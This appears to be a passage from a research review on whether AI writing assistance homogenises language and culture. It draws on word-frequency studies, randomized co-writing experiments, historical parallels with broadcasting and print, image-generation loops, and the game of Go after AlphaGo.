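Their more direct test measured the share of four-word phrases that occur in more than one paper, using samples of 25 papers a year. The share stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 percent from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 percent from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39 percent in 2026. This is poor evidence of narrowing, because the rise was small, began three years too early, and disappeared when AI use should have been highest. The measurement also required care, since in a first attempt the most widely shared phrases of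 2020 came from the publisher's copyright notice.

#### Groups that converged and writers who diverged

Differences in word use have narrowed most clearly between countries. Before 2023, biomedical authors in countries where most people are not native English speakers used the words that mark AI writing much less than authors in English-speaking countries. Holzwarth and her colleagues found that by 2025 the frequency was almost the same in both groups. AI editing probably caused most of this change, and the authors' own habits may not have converged. A Korean author whose paper now reads like an Australian's may write English exactly as before and have a model edit it.

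Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, followed individual writers, which most of these studies can't do. They scored text by how much easier it was for a recent language model to predict than for one trained only on writing from before 2022. Of 2,100 people who posted on the chat service Discord both before and after ChatGPT's release, 18 percent moved towards the AI-like style and 21 percent kept their distance from it. 41 percent changed their style only moderately but wrote more about AI. The rest fitted no group.

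Those labels are based only on scores, since nobody asked the writers what they were doing. But an average over all 2,100 writers would have hidden their different responses. When some people move towards the models and others don't, the differences between people may well grow.

### Words that became known as AI words

Doshi and Li's average scores also reversed. They rose 23 percent on Discord by mid-2023, then fell 18 percent from that peak by 2024, ending almost where they started (1.23 × 0.82 ≈ 1.01). Scores for computer science papers rose and fell in much the same way, even though AI use in scientific writing was growing.

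The retreat is clearer in individual words. CHI authors used "delve" 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. But "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 over the same years. Of 17 known AI words that Kosch and his colleagues checked, 11 had more than doubled by 2024, but only 6 were still at that level in 2026, so a list of AI words goes out of date within a couple of years.

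Notorious words such as "delve" may have declined because writers started deleting them or because AI companies made their models use them less. The two explanations are hard to separate in papers, but podcasts offer some evidence. There, "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT. In the sample of all kinds of podcasts, where it had risen by only 9 percent, it ended up 35 percent below that level. If speakers had only been hearing the word less from ChatGPT, they should have gone back to their old habits. They seem to have avoided it on purpose, as many academics were already doing in their writing, according to Fortune (2025). People who had never picked the word up from a chatbot may have dropped it too, to avoid sounding like one.

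This avoidance disadvantages people who learned English from books and have always used such words, because listeners may now assume they use AI carelessly. Yakura's team expects non-native speakers, who benefit most from AI's help with formal English, to be at risk of this stigma.

Publicity could also have raised the counts, because a host who jokes about ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" adds to the count for that word. But publicity can't explain much of the earlier rise. The average growth of the models' characteristic words in Yakura's data hardly changes when "delve" is excluded. At CHI, the 2024 increase was almost as large in papers that never mention language models as in those that do.

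The words on Pew's list, which includes "tapestry" and "pivotal", were no more common on recent web pages in early 2026 than in early 2024, at about 26 uses per 10,000 words. Over the same two years, the share of .com pages with signs of AI more than doubled. Em dashes, which the models also overuse, rose from about 5 to 11 per 10,000 words. CHI papers had a similar jump in dashes in 2026, to the highest rate in the conference's history, though that figure is based on a single year's papers.

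## Controlled experiments on AI help and variety

Word counts don't show whether AI help is making people's writing more alike. Randomized experiments, like the trials of AI scribes, can test this by comparing people who get the help with people who write alone.

### How researchers measure variety

The spread of a single measure, such as sentence length, is easy to calculate, but the content of a story is harder to quantify. Most researchers run each text through an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. They scale each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, then multiply the matching numbers in two lists and add up the results. The total, called the cosine similarity, is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

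Suppose three people write a story alone, three others write one with AI, and the embedding model gives each story only two numbers.

| Group | Story A | Story B | Story C | A and B | A and C | B and C | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| With AI | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

For stories B and C in the top row, the sum is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The AI group's average is higher, so its stories are more alike. Real experiments use the same method on far more pairs. For example, 100 essays make 4,950 pairs. Some papers subtract the average from 1, so that a higher figure means more variety.

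The numbers in an embedding have no plain meaning, and different embedding models give different results, so a similarity of 0.75 in one paper can't be compared with a similarity of 0.17 in another. For this reason, Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, used seven embedding models and four measures of shared wording, and looked for a pattern across them. They also note that the scores within a group depend on one another, since one odd essay lowers every essay's average similarity. An ordinary significance test doesn't account for this, so it makes a difference look more certain than it is.

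### The early experiments

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) describes one of the earliest experiments. The researchers hired 38 freelance writers and copyeditors to write essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's feedback. When writers used a model, pressing Tab brought up five possible continuations. Writers accepted a suggestion about 70 percent of the time, and each model supplied roughly a third of the text.

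Padmakumar and He had another model summarize each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much of the wording each pair of lists shared. The average similarity was 0.154 for essays that people wrote alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT increase, about 8 percent, was statistically significant. In the InstructGPT essays, 2.3 percent of five-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.9 percent in the solo essays. The similarity comparison used an ordinary significance test, but a sounder test, on the number of distinct key points, gave a consistent result.

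The sentences that people typed themselves stayed as varied as before, so the writers had not changed how they wrote within a session. The loss of variety came from the passages that InstructGPT supplied. GPT-3 supplied just as much text without making the essays more alike, which suggests that InstructGPT's extra training on human feedback caused the loss. Juzek and Ward suspect that the same stage of training led models to overuse "delve".

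In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested AI help at an earlier stage of writing by giving some writers plot ideas from an AI. Their stories were rated more creative but resembled one another more than stories written without those ideas. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), which summarizes the result, calls this combination a paradox. It also reports that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT had more similar ideas than people who brainstormed without it, and cites a comparison in which each essay by a person added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as each essay by GPT-4.

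Differences between groups can also narrow. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote four short texts in English, three about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity and a festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Whenever any of 65 randomly chosen participants paused, GPT-4o suggested text in grey after the cursor, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

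The suggestions saved both groups effort, but they saved the Americans more. They also made the Indian participants write more like the Americans, both in which foods they named and in how they described their own food and festivals, which they did as an outsider might. The groups were small, with 24 to 36 people in each, and the participants were online workers comfortable in English. But the design resembles how many people use AI in an email program, where they can't tell the tool where they are from and can only accept or ignore its suggestions.

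### Which features of an essay narrow

Companies have since replaced all of these models, and experiments from 2026 test more precisely which kinds of variety shrink and when. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) started with 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the American electoral college. GPT-5-mini revised each essay three times, following a different instruction each time. One was simply to improve the essay. Another was to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments with replies, and link the paragraphs better. The last was to rewrite the essay in the model's own way. GPT-5-mini also wrote 1,375 essays from scratch, bringing the total to 6,875. GPT-5 then graded every essay from 1 to 5 on five features of its structure.

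The table shows how much the variance among the students' essays changed after each kind of rewriting.

| Feature | "Improve" | Detailed instructions | "Rewrite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections between ideas and paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Departure from a standard essay plan | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between general claims and examples | +36% | +41% | +31% |

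Two features narrowed and one widened under every instruction. The range of viewpoints also widened under the vague instructions, but under the detailed one the change was too small to distinguish from no change. Depth of argument narrowed under the two vague instructions and widened under the detailed one. Inoshita and colleagues take this as evidence that narrowing depends on how people use AI.

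The reversal is real, but the 89 percent figure makes it look larger than it is. The students' essays barely differed in depth to begin with, and their typical distance from the average rose from 0.27 to 0.37 points on the five-point scale. With the detailed instructions, the essays still became more uniform in their connections and overall plan.

A teacher would want some of the narrowing. When GPT-5-mini improved the essays, the third with the weakest connections rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07, while the strongest third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. Nearly all the lost variety therefore came from the weaker essays catching up. The results for originality are less welcome, because the 34 essays that departed most from the standard plan fell from 2.86 to 2.05.

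The study had no live writers, so nobody rejected a sentence or asked for another version. OpenAI's models did both the rewriting and the grading, and a grader with only five possible marks may miss differences among competent essays.

### How AI editing changes meaning

A cautious writer might ask AI only to correct a finished draft. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays for and against self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their own drafts after receiving comments from an expert, so their revisions could be compared with AI revisions based on the same comments. The researchers gave the drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with instructions ranging from general revision to fixing only the grammar.

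Judging by the embeddings, the students' own revisions were small and moved their essays in many directions. The models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in much the same direction, whichever company's model did the editing. The model-edited essays also ended up less diverse. When people revised, the share of each part of speech generally changed by less than 5 percent. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent.

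Grammar corrections sometimes reversed what the student meant. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", and that perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, instructed to edit the grammar, wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits but that America was still not ready, so the sentence no longer made sense.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a randomized trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of those 55 either avoided it or used it mainly for information and advice, and their essays looked much like those of the control group, which had no AI. The rest relied on it heavily, and their essays were 69 percent more likely than the control group's to take no side. The heavy users said their essays were less creative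 and less in their own voice, yet they were just as satisfied with them.

Access to the model was randomly assigned, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong view on money and happiness may have been the ones who let the model write, so the 69 percent can't all be attributed to AI. The editing experiment doesn't have this weakness, because every model received every essay.

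### Rewards for originality

Jo and Raghavan argued that earlier experiments exaggerate how much AI help reduces variety, because the participants had little reason to be original and often could only accept or reject a suggestion. They ran one study in which 200 people wrote a short story and another in which 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. In each study, a random half of the participants had a chat window with GPT-5-mini beside the text editor and could use it as they wished. Independently of this, half expected a bonus for technical quality and half expected one for originality, which only the most original entries would win.

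In both studies, most people with AI asked it for at least one complete draft, including 91 percent of the story writers and 83 percent of the pitch writers. The first drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with the narrator waking up. People then edited the drafts heavily, and the finished texts were much more varied. They were still more alike than the texts people wrote alone, and the difference was significant in 19 of the 28 comparisons that used embeddings.

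The reward mattered most for the camera pitches. On one widely used embedding measure, AI raised average similarity by 0.117 among writers offered a quality bonus and by 0.030 among those offered an originality bonus. The originality bonus therefore removed about three quarters of the increase, plus or minus 35 percentage points. For the stories, the increase was 0.062 with the quality bonus and 0.043 with the originality bonus, and the margin of error was too wide to tell whether the reward had any effect.

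In the story study, one group of writers was also told that they were entering a competition with thousands of submissions, while the other was told that they were writing for an introductory class. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the request to stand out. This hardly matters to a teacher or an editor, since a request costs nothing and either the bonus or the request might work.

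Writers who aimed for originality used the AI about as often as those who aimed for quality, but copied less from it. In the typical finished pitch, 67 percent of the short word sequences came from the AI when the writer aimed for originality, compared with 87 percent when the writer aimed for quality. Story writers who copied little produced stories as varied as those of people without AI, but they chose how much to copy and might have written unusual stories anyway.

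In the story study, the people who copied most reported more experience of writing with AI than the rest, averaging 1.84 against 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 4. This counts against the hope that people will produce more original work with these tools as they get used to them. The originality group's pitches scored slightly lower on technical quality, but were still more varied than other pitches with the same quality score.

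### One assistant or two

The narrowing in Padmakumar and He's study might have come from everyone using the same AI assistant. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had 247 people write a creative essay and an argumentative one, in about five minutes each. One group had no AI. Another had one assistant, either ChatGPT or Claude, that commented on their writing in messages of up to 50 words. A third group had both assistants, each with a different role. On the argumentative essay, for example, one raised counterarguments while the other checked the evidence.

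| Help | Average similarity of ideas |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| One assistant | 0.748 |
| Two assistants with different roles | 0.737 |

People's ideas were slightly more alike with one assistant, and about as varied with two assistants as with none. The gap between one and two assistants is only suggestive, since chance would produce a gap that large in about 6 or 7 experiments out of 100. The gap also can't be attributed to the number of assistants alone, because the two-assistant group had more comments, models from two companies and specialized roles.

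The variety probably did not come from combining assistants from different companies. Half of the people with one assistant had ChatGPT and half had Claude, and that group's ideas still converged. The specialized roles are a more likely source, and giving one model two roles would be an easy way to check.

Essays improved by about a third of a point on a five-point scale with one assistant and a quarter of a point with two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People found the single assistant more helpful, and those with two more often felt overwhelmed or confused. So a person choosing for their own benefit would probably pick one assistant, although the group's ideas were more varied with two.

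### Where a person joins the chain

Offices and publishers increasingly let AI do most of a job and have a person do one part. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* by having chains of contributors produce short stories. One contributor planned the story, the next wrote it, and two rounds of review and revision followed. Some chains used only people, some used only GPT-4 Turbo, and some used GPT-4 Turbo with people doing one kind of task. The study had 333 participants and produced 427 story versions, which 227 other people rated for creativity without knowing who had written them.

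The figures below are 1 minus the average similarity, so higher means more varied.

| What people did | Variety of the stories |
|---|---|
| Every stage | 0.53 |
| Revising only | 0.40 |
| Planning only | 0.36 |
| Writing only | 0.28 |
| Reviewing only | 0.21 |
| Nothing | 0.19 |

Human reviewers added almost no variety, because the model could ignore their advice or incorporate it without changing the plot. First drafts were about equally varied whether a person had written the plan or the draft. The model's later revisions removed more variety from drafts that people had written than from drafts that followed a person's plan.

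Human revision added the most variety because no AI stage followed to undo it. The human-revised stories averaged 4.54 out of 7 for creativity, against 5.10 for the all-AI chains and 4.35 for the all-human ones. Li and colleagues recommend having humans do the planning, since that kept creativity near the all-AI level, though the differences in creativity among the four mixed arrangements could be due to chance.

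When a model revised a story written by a model, the measured variety rose slightly, by 0.024. Li and colleagues traced this rise to paraphrasing, which changes a story's embedding but not its plot. People more often cut an element of the story or turned it into something else. The study also compares one program, in the all-AI chains, with dozens of people. Twenty-four stories by one novelist would probably resemble each other too. The risk for culture is that a very large number of people might write with the same program.

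### The argument about design

These experiments support the view that the loss of variety depends on everyone giving one model the same vague request and keeping most of what it produces. Other studies point the same way. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having the model invent 300 plots while playing ten different characters. It concludes that the loss of variety may come from everyone using the model the same way, not from any limit of the technology. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) found that stories' genres did not become significantly more similar when people still helped with the ideas and the outline.

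Mixing people and AI might add variety. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), stories developed over many rounds in networks of people, AI programs, or both. The AI-only stories started out the most varied but grew more alike. The mixed network's stories started about as varied as the human network's, then gained the most variety and ended up the most varied. The high initial variety of the AI-only stories contrasts with Li and colleagues' result, where all-AI stories were much less varied than all-human ones, so these comparisons depend heavily on the set-up.

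The objection is that most people won't use any of these arrangements. They will open whichever assistant came with their phone or word processor, type something like "please improve this", and keep much of the answer. The experiments provide some evidence for this. More than four in five of Jo and Raghavan's participants who had AI asked it for at least one complete draft, and those with more experience of AI tended to copy more. Kumar and colleagues report that writers found one assistant more helpful than two. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Chrome and Edge browsers already come with automatic text suggestions switched on.

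High stakes don't reliably prevent it either. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, forbade its reviewers to have AI write their reviews, and senior colleagues could see each reviewer's name. Yet a detection program classed 21 percent of the 75,000 reviews for 2026 as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared 9,000 of these with human reviews of the same papers. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores, 4.43 against 4.13 on average, and were more than twice as likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work. They focused less on whether the paper was clear.

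College admissions are closer to the competition Jo and Raghavan describe, because each applicant wants to stand out. Even so, they cite a 2026 study that found the surface features of admissions essays had become more similar since language models spread. Whether applicants' stories have also become more alike is still an open question.

The insurance example from the theory section helps explain why defaults persist. A writer gets the whole benefit of a better essay, while the harm from a thousand similar essays falls mostly on their readers. Unless someone rewards originality, as Jo and Raghavan did, the writer has no reason to spend an extra half hour on variety. On that reasoning, advising users will achieve less than changing the product. An AI company could, at little cost, give each user's assistant a different character or have it ask for the user's own plan before drafting. But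 users who prefer a quick draft may switch to a competitor that provides one.

### After the help stops

All the similarity scores above come from texts that people wrote while they had access to the AI, so the scores can't show whether the narrowing continues after people lose that access.

Kumar and colleagues tested people after withdrawing the help, though on mathematics, not variety. The 315 participants worked on two problems and then discussed them with AI programs or, in the control group, moved on without feedback. After a minute of playing Tetris, they worked on two similar problems unaided. The control group got about 42 percent right, and people who had had an AI tutor got about 59 percent. With a tutor and two AI "classmates" that made typical mistakes, the figure was about 65 percent, though chance could account for the gap between the last two groups. The tutor gave hints instead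 of answers, so the experiment shows that AI can teach over a few minutes when designed to.

Jo and Raghavan cite four earlier papers as suggesting that AI can improve people's work in the short term but may weaken their independent creative performance once the AI is gone. One of the four, published by Kumar and others in 2025, reports a set of randomized experiments. Yakura's team found that people kept using a chatbot's words a few minutes after it had left the conversation.

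A test of lasting change would give a random half of a large group an AI assistant for several months, then ask everyone to write without one and compare how similar the texts were within each half. It would cost much more than paying online workers for a 20-minute task, and it would be hard to stop the other half from using AI at home.

The experiments also don't let people choose their tools the way they do in daily life. The researchers picked one or two models and one way of using them, and most of the participants were online workers on a short deadline. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) similarly criticizes existing studies for covering only a few fixed combinations of agents, tasks and users.

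The experiments also used older models. Li and colleagues' 2026 paper used GPT-4 Turbo, and Jo and Raghavan gave their writers GPT-5-mini but graded the stories with a GPT-6 model. Newer models write better, which could lead people to keep more of the generated text. They also follow detailed instructions better, which would help anyone who asks for something unusual.

Control groups that don't use AI are getting harder to find. Among the people Kumar and colleagues recruited, 49 percent in the mathematics experiment and 41 percent in the writing experiment failed the checks or handed in unusable work, probably in part because many were automated programs. Li and colleagues barred their writers from using AI, but several people in different chains submitted the same story about a dragon and a world without pain. They removed 40 of the 467 stories, including those duplicates and others that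 showed signs of AI or pasted text. Any AI text that such checks missed would make unaided writing look more uniform than it is, so the experiments may understate how much AI narrows what people write.

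## Long-run records and simulations of cultural uniformity

Most experiments on AI writing last minutes or hours, while forecasts of a uniform culture concern decades, and chatbots are too new to have produced decades of data. Radio, television, the web and the printing press are old enough to show what happens when millions of people start hearing or reading the same thing, though each differs from AI in important ways.

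### Broadcasting and dialects

When radio spread in the 1920s and 1930s, some commentators hoped that announcers would teach the public to speak well, and others feared that careless announcers would teach it to speak badly. Both groups generally assumed that regional accents would fade with each generation because everyone heard the same broadcasts. People made the same prediction again about television.

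In 1997 the linguist William Labov reported nearly the opposite. His team was mapping American pronunciation from recorded interviews with hundreds of people, and he told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Drifting Apart, in So Many Words*) that big-city dialects seemed more different from each other than they had been 50 or 100 years earlier. Philadelphians, for example, were increasingly dropping the "l" from the middle of words, pronouncing "New Balance" as "New Ba-ance". Rural dialects were weakening, but most Americans lived in cities.

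William Stewart, a linguist at the City University of New York, disagreed entirely. He pointed out that he and the reporter, born an ocean apart, talked just alike, whereas a visitor to the Continental Congress could have told where each delegate came from by his speech. Stewart credited mobility and the growth of the middle class. The two views may be compatible, since educated people who move around for work could converge while working-class speech in the cities diverged. The linguists in the article agreed that television spreads catchwords but doesn't determine how people talk. One of them, Guy Bailey, explained, "You don't really talk back to your TV."

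The Canadian linguist J. K. Chambers made the fullest case against television's influence on speech in *Talk the Talk?*, an essay for the American broadcaster PBS. He looked at situations where the influence should be easy to see. Black residents of inner-city Philadelphia heard up to eight hours of standard English a day on television and in school, yet their dialect was drifting further from it. Uptalk, the habit of ending statements with the intonation of a question, spread through the English-speaking world before newsreaders or sitcom characters used it. A hearing boy named Vincent, whose deaf parents signed to him and encouraged him to watch television, had not learned to speak by age three.

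Vincent's case proves less than the other two. It shows that television can't teach a child a first language, but television might still slightly change the accent of somebody who already has one. A study in Glasgow tested that possibility.

#### The Glasgow exception

Some young Glaswegians had begun to say "fink" for "think" and to replace the "l" in "milk" with a vowel, as Londoners do. In *Television can also be a factor in language change* (2013), Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues tested several possible reasons. They recorded 36 adolescents and 12 adults from one working-class district and asked about their friends, pastimes and television viewing. The position of the sound in the word predicted the new pronunciations best, followed by the social groups and practices the teenagers took part in. Strong emotional involvement with *EastEnders*, a soap opera set in London, came next and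 was a better predictor than having friends or relatives in England.

Stuart-Smith, in *Bridging the gap(s)*, cautions that this shows little. The vowels she tested had no link with television. For a third consonant change, "v" for the "th" in "brother", the link disappeared when she left out one boy who was unusually quick to pick up new sounds. The teenagers were also poor at imitating *EastEnders* characters on request, and those who used the new sounds didn't use them in the same pattern as the characters. A correlation can't rule out that teenagers who tend to adopt new sounds also happen to love soap operas. The University of Glasgow's *Watching television can be a factor in accent change* quotes the researchers calling for larger samples.

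The forecast that broadcasting would erase dialects failed, though broadcasting may have slightly changed a few sounds. Nobody can observe how accents would have developed without television, and they might have diverged even more. More recently, the linguist Jennifer Cramer said in an interview for an article carried by Jewish World Review that research since the invention of television still shows no general convergence. She added that social media had given some of her Appalachian students a platform for their pride in the region.

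The record is less reassuring about vocabulary. For each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s, Chambers lists phrases that people picked up from television, films or rap music, and he notes that the faster a fad spreads, the sooner people look for something newer. The word "delve" rose and fell in podcasts in a similar way. If this pattern holds, AI could change the words people use without making people sound alike.

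### English on the web and spelling in print

In the 1990s many people expected the internet to push the world towards English. A 1997 survey by the Internet Society and the software company Alis Technologies found that about 82 percent of home pages were in English. By 2025 the share was about half, according to W3Techs, a company that surveys popular websites.

Both figures count websites, not pages or readers, and they miss conversations inside apps such as WeChat. Daniel Pimienta, who runs an observatory of languages on the internet, argues that checking one language per site overlooks the other languages on multilingual sites. He estimates that English's share is nearer 20 percent. Machine translation also accounts for some of the growth in other languages. In 2024, researchers at Amazon found that it was common in web text in less widely used languages.

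If the web grew a hundredfold while English fell from 82 to 49 percent of it, the amount of English online still grew about sixtyfold. Roughly 1.5 billion people speak English, under a fifth of the world's population, so the language is heavily over-represented if it accounts for half of all sites and roughly proportionate if it accounts for 20 percent. Either way, the people who came online later mostly used their own languages there, and engineers changed the software to display their scripts.

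Print made English spelling largely uniform. In 1490 William Caxton, who had set up England's first press, wrote about a merchant who asked a woman in Kent for "egges". She replied that she spoke no French, and understood only when someone else asked for "eyren". Caxton wondered which word a printer should use. Early printers also spelled inconsistently, because adding or dropping a letter helped them fill a line to the margin. Spelling in print had largely settled by the late seventeenth century, about two hundred years after Caxton's first books, but private letters remained irregular for longer. Dictionaries and schools then fixed the printed spellings, with some American exceptions.

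Print made spelling more uniform, with the help of editors and teachers who corrected mistakes, but pronunciation never followed, because teachers don't mark pupils down for their accents. A Glaswegian who says "hink", one who says "fink" and a Texan all write "think".

### What AI does that earlier media could not

Bailey's explanation for television's weak influence on speech doesn't apply to chatbots, because people talk back to them. If conversation is what changes how people speak, AI is better placed than broadcasting to do so. The picture-game experiment, in which players kept a chatbot's word for "mug", suggests that talking with a chatbot has this effect at least briefly.

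*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) compares AI with print and search engines in more detail. AI produces new wording instead of retrieving existing text, and it offers that wording while a person is still deciding what to say. A handful of companies' models do this in many fields at once, and users can't see the choices that made the models more likely to produce one phrase than another. The spread of an AI's most common phrasing can standardise language much as a dictionary does, but without anyone having decided on a standard and without named editors whom readers can argue with.

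AI also works against uniformity by translating. A translator lets two people keep their own languages, and a free program extends that service to almost everybody. Fewer people then need to learn English to read a manual or sell abroad, but they also have less need to learn other foreign languages.

The best evidence on this comes from the United States. In *Lost in Translation*, Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared local labour markets that took up Google Translate to different degrees between 2010 and 2023. For each extra percentage point of use, translators' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that employers would otherwise have created more than 28,000 additional translator jobs. Demand for workers who spoke Spanish, Chinese, German, Japanese or French also grew more slowly where people used the program more. Places that take up new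 software quickly may differ in other ways, and most of the period came before chatbots, which translate better.

The effect of machine translation on learning languages for their own sake is harder to find. Enrolment in foreign-language courses at American colleges fell by 16.6 percent between 2016 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, while enrolment in Korean rose by 38 percent. Machine translation can hardly explain both changes. In late 2025 the language app Duolingo reported over 50 million daily users, about a third more than a year before. Some were studying chess or mathematics, though, and using the app does not necessarily mean learning a language.

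Translation might spread uniformity across borders if every language picks up the same models' phrasing habits. Juzek's study of news in 34 languages already raised this possibility.

### What models do when left alone

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, removed people from the process. One program drew a picture from a sentence, another described the picture in words, and the first drew a new picture from that description. They repeated this for 100 rounds from each of 100 deliberately varied sentences, at seven temperatures (a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words), which made 700 chains.

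One chain began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents, then moved to people reading in a library, a grand library, and finally a luxurious red room. Across all the chains, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". With more randomness, the chains changed more at each step but ended with much the same kinds of scene.

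The count of 12 groups is uncertain because it depends on a statistical rule for deciding how many groups to form. The rule usually gave 15 to 20 when the researchers applied it to each temperature separately. Some of the groups are also broad, such as "sports and action imagery". But the drift appeared with all 16 combinations of four drawing programs and four describing programs. The choice of describing program accounted for about 13.6 percent of the variation in how far a chain moved at each step, and the choice of drawing program for 0.2 percent, so the loss seems to happen mainly when a picture is described in words.

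In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, some chains settled after about 100 and then jumped to a different generic scene several hundred rounds later, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*. A second study, *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), found that successive pictures usually resembled each other closely from the second round on. This shows that a chain settles quickly, but not that many chains settle on the same picture.

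People who pass on a story from memory also lose detail and drift towards what they expect, as the psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed in the 1930s. But expectations vary from person to person, while every chain that uses the same pair of programs has the same biases, which Hintze traces largely to the photographs people choose to take.

Using different companies' models may not do much to reduce uniformity. In the 2025 study *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues put thousands of open-ended requests to more than 70 language models. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. The request was minimal, and many people would also have said "river", but it is hard to imagine 1,250 people producing only two ideas. The result fits the finding that writers who used either ChatGPT or Claude still had somewhat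 similar ideas.

Neither test measures what happens when people choose among the outputs, discard most of them and learn from the rest. The longest record of that process comes from a board game.

### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Strong programs became public the next year, and professionals began studying with them.

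In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. They scored each game's novelty as 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence not seen before in their data, so a game with a new sequence at move 10 scored 50. These scores tend to fall over time because the stock of known sequences keeps growing, but they rose sharply after 2016. The quality of play, which had barely changed in 66 years, also improved.

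The players had not simply memorized the program's moves. Move quality also improved among the roughly 60 percent of moves that differed from the program's first choice, and in moves 21 to 50, by which point the players in practically every game have reached a position they have never seen.

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that corner play in Go became more uniform after strong programs came out. The study covered standard corner patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a quarter of the board, in nearly 70,000 games. The four most popular patterns made up 8 to 13 percent of those played in the 15 years before the programs, and 37 percent afterward. A concentration index, the sum of each pattern's squared share, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. This is equivalent to going from about 200 equally popular patterns to about 20.

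Both findings can be true because novelty compares a move with past play, while concentration compares it with what other players are doing that year. A move nobody had tried in 2015 could be standard by 2018, so Go changed and became more uniform at the same time. The best players converged most. In 2021, ten patterns covered 66.8 percent of those that the top tenth of professionals played, compared with 52.6 percent for the bottom tenth.

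The change AI brought to Go looks smaller against four centuries of play. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examines the first two moves of 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. The mix of opening moves changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years the pace of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. Variety had already reached its lowest points in 1996 and 2012, while players were moving from many small circles into a few large international ones. The surge of new openings in the early 1930s was much bigger than any change AI has brought. However, the first two moves are a coarse measure and would mostly miss AI's influence on corner patterns.

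Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that many players and fans find today's openings repetitive, and that the top-ranked Shin Jin-seo matches the AI's choice over 37 percent of the time. That rate alone doesn't prove copying, because about 40 percent of all the professional moves in Shin and colleagues' data, most of them played before AI, also matched the program's choice. The two figures may cover different parts of the game, however.

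Go players also have an unusually good reason to converge on the same moves, because a move either raises the chance of winning or it doesn't. A metaphor about time can't be scored this way, so writers who converge give up variety without being certain that the result is better.

### Two frameworks and the evidence for them

Two papers from 2026 try to say what researchers would have to observe before concluding that AI had made language more uniform.

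*When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (Han, 2026) starts from the linguist Salikoko Mufwene's idea of a feature pool, which is all the competing words, sounds and constructions in a community. Each speaker encounters only part of the pool and builds a version of the language by selecting from that part. The language changes when many people select the same thing. Han writes the chance of encountering a variant f as P(f | E), where E is everything that determines whom a person hears and reads. A language model changes this to P(f | E, M).

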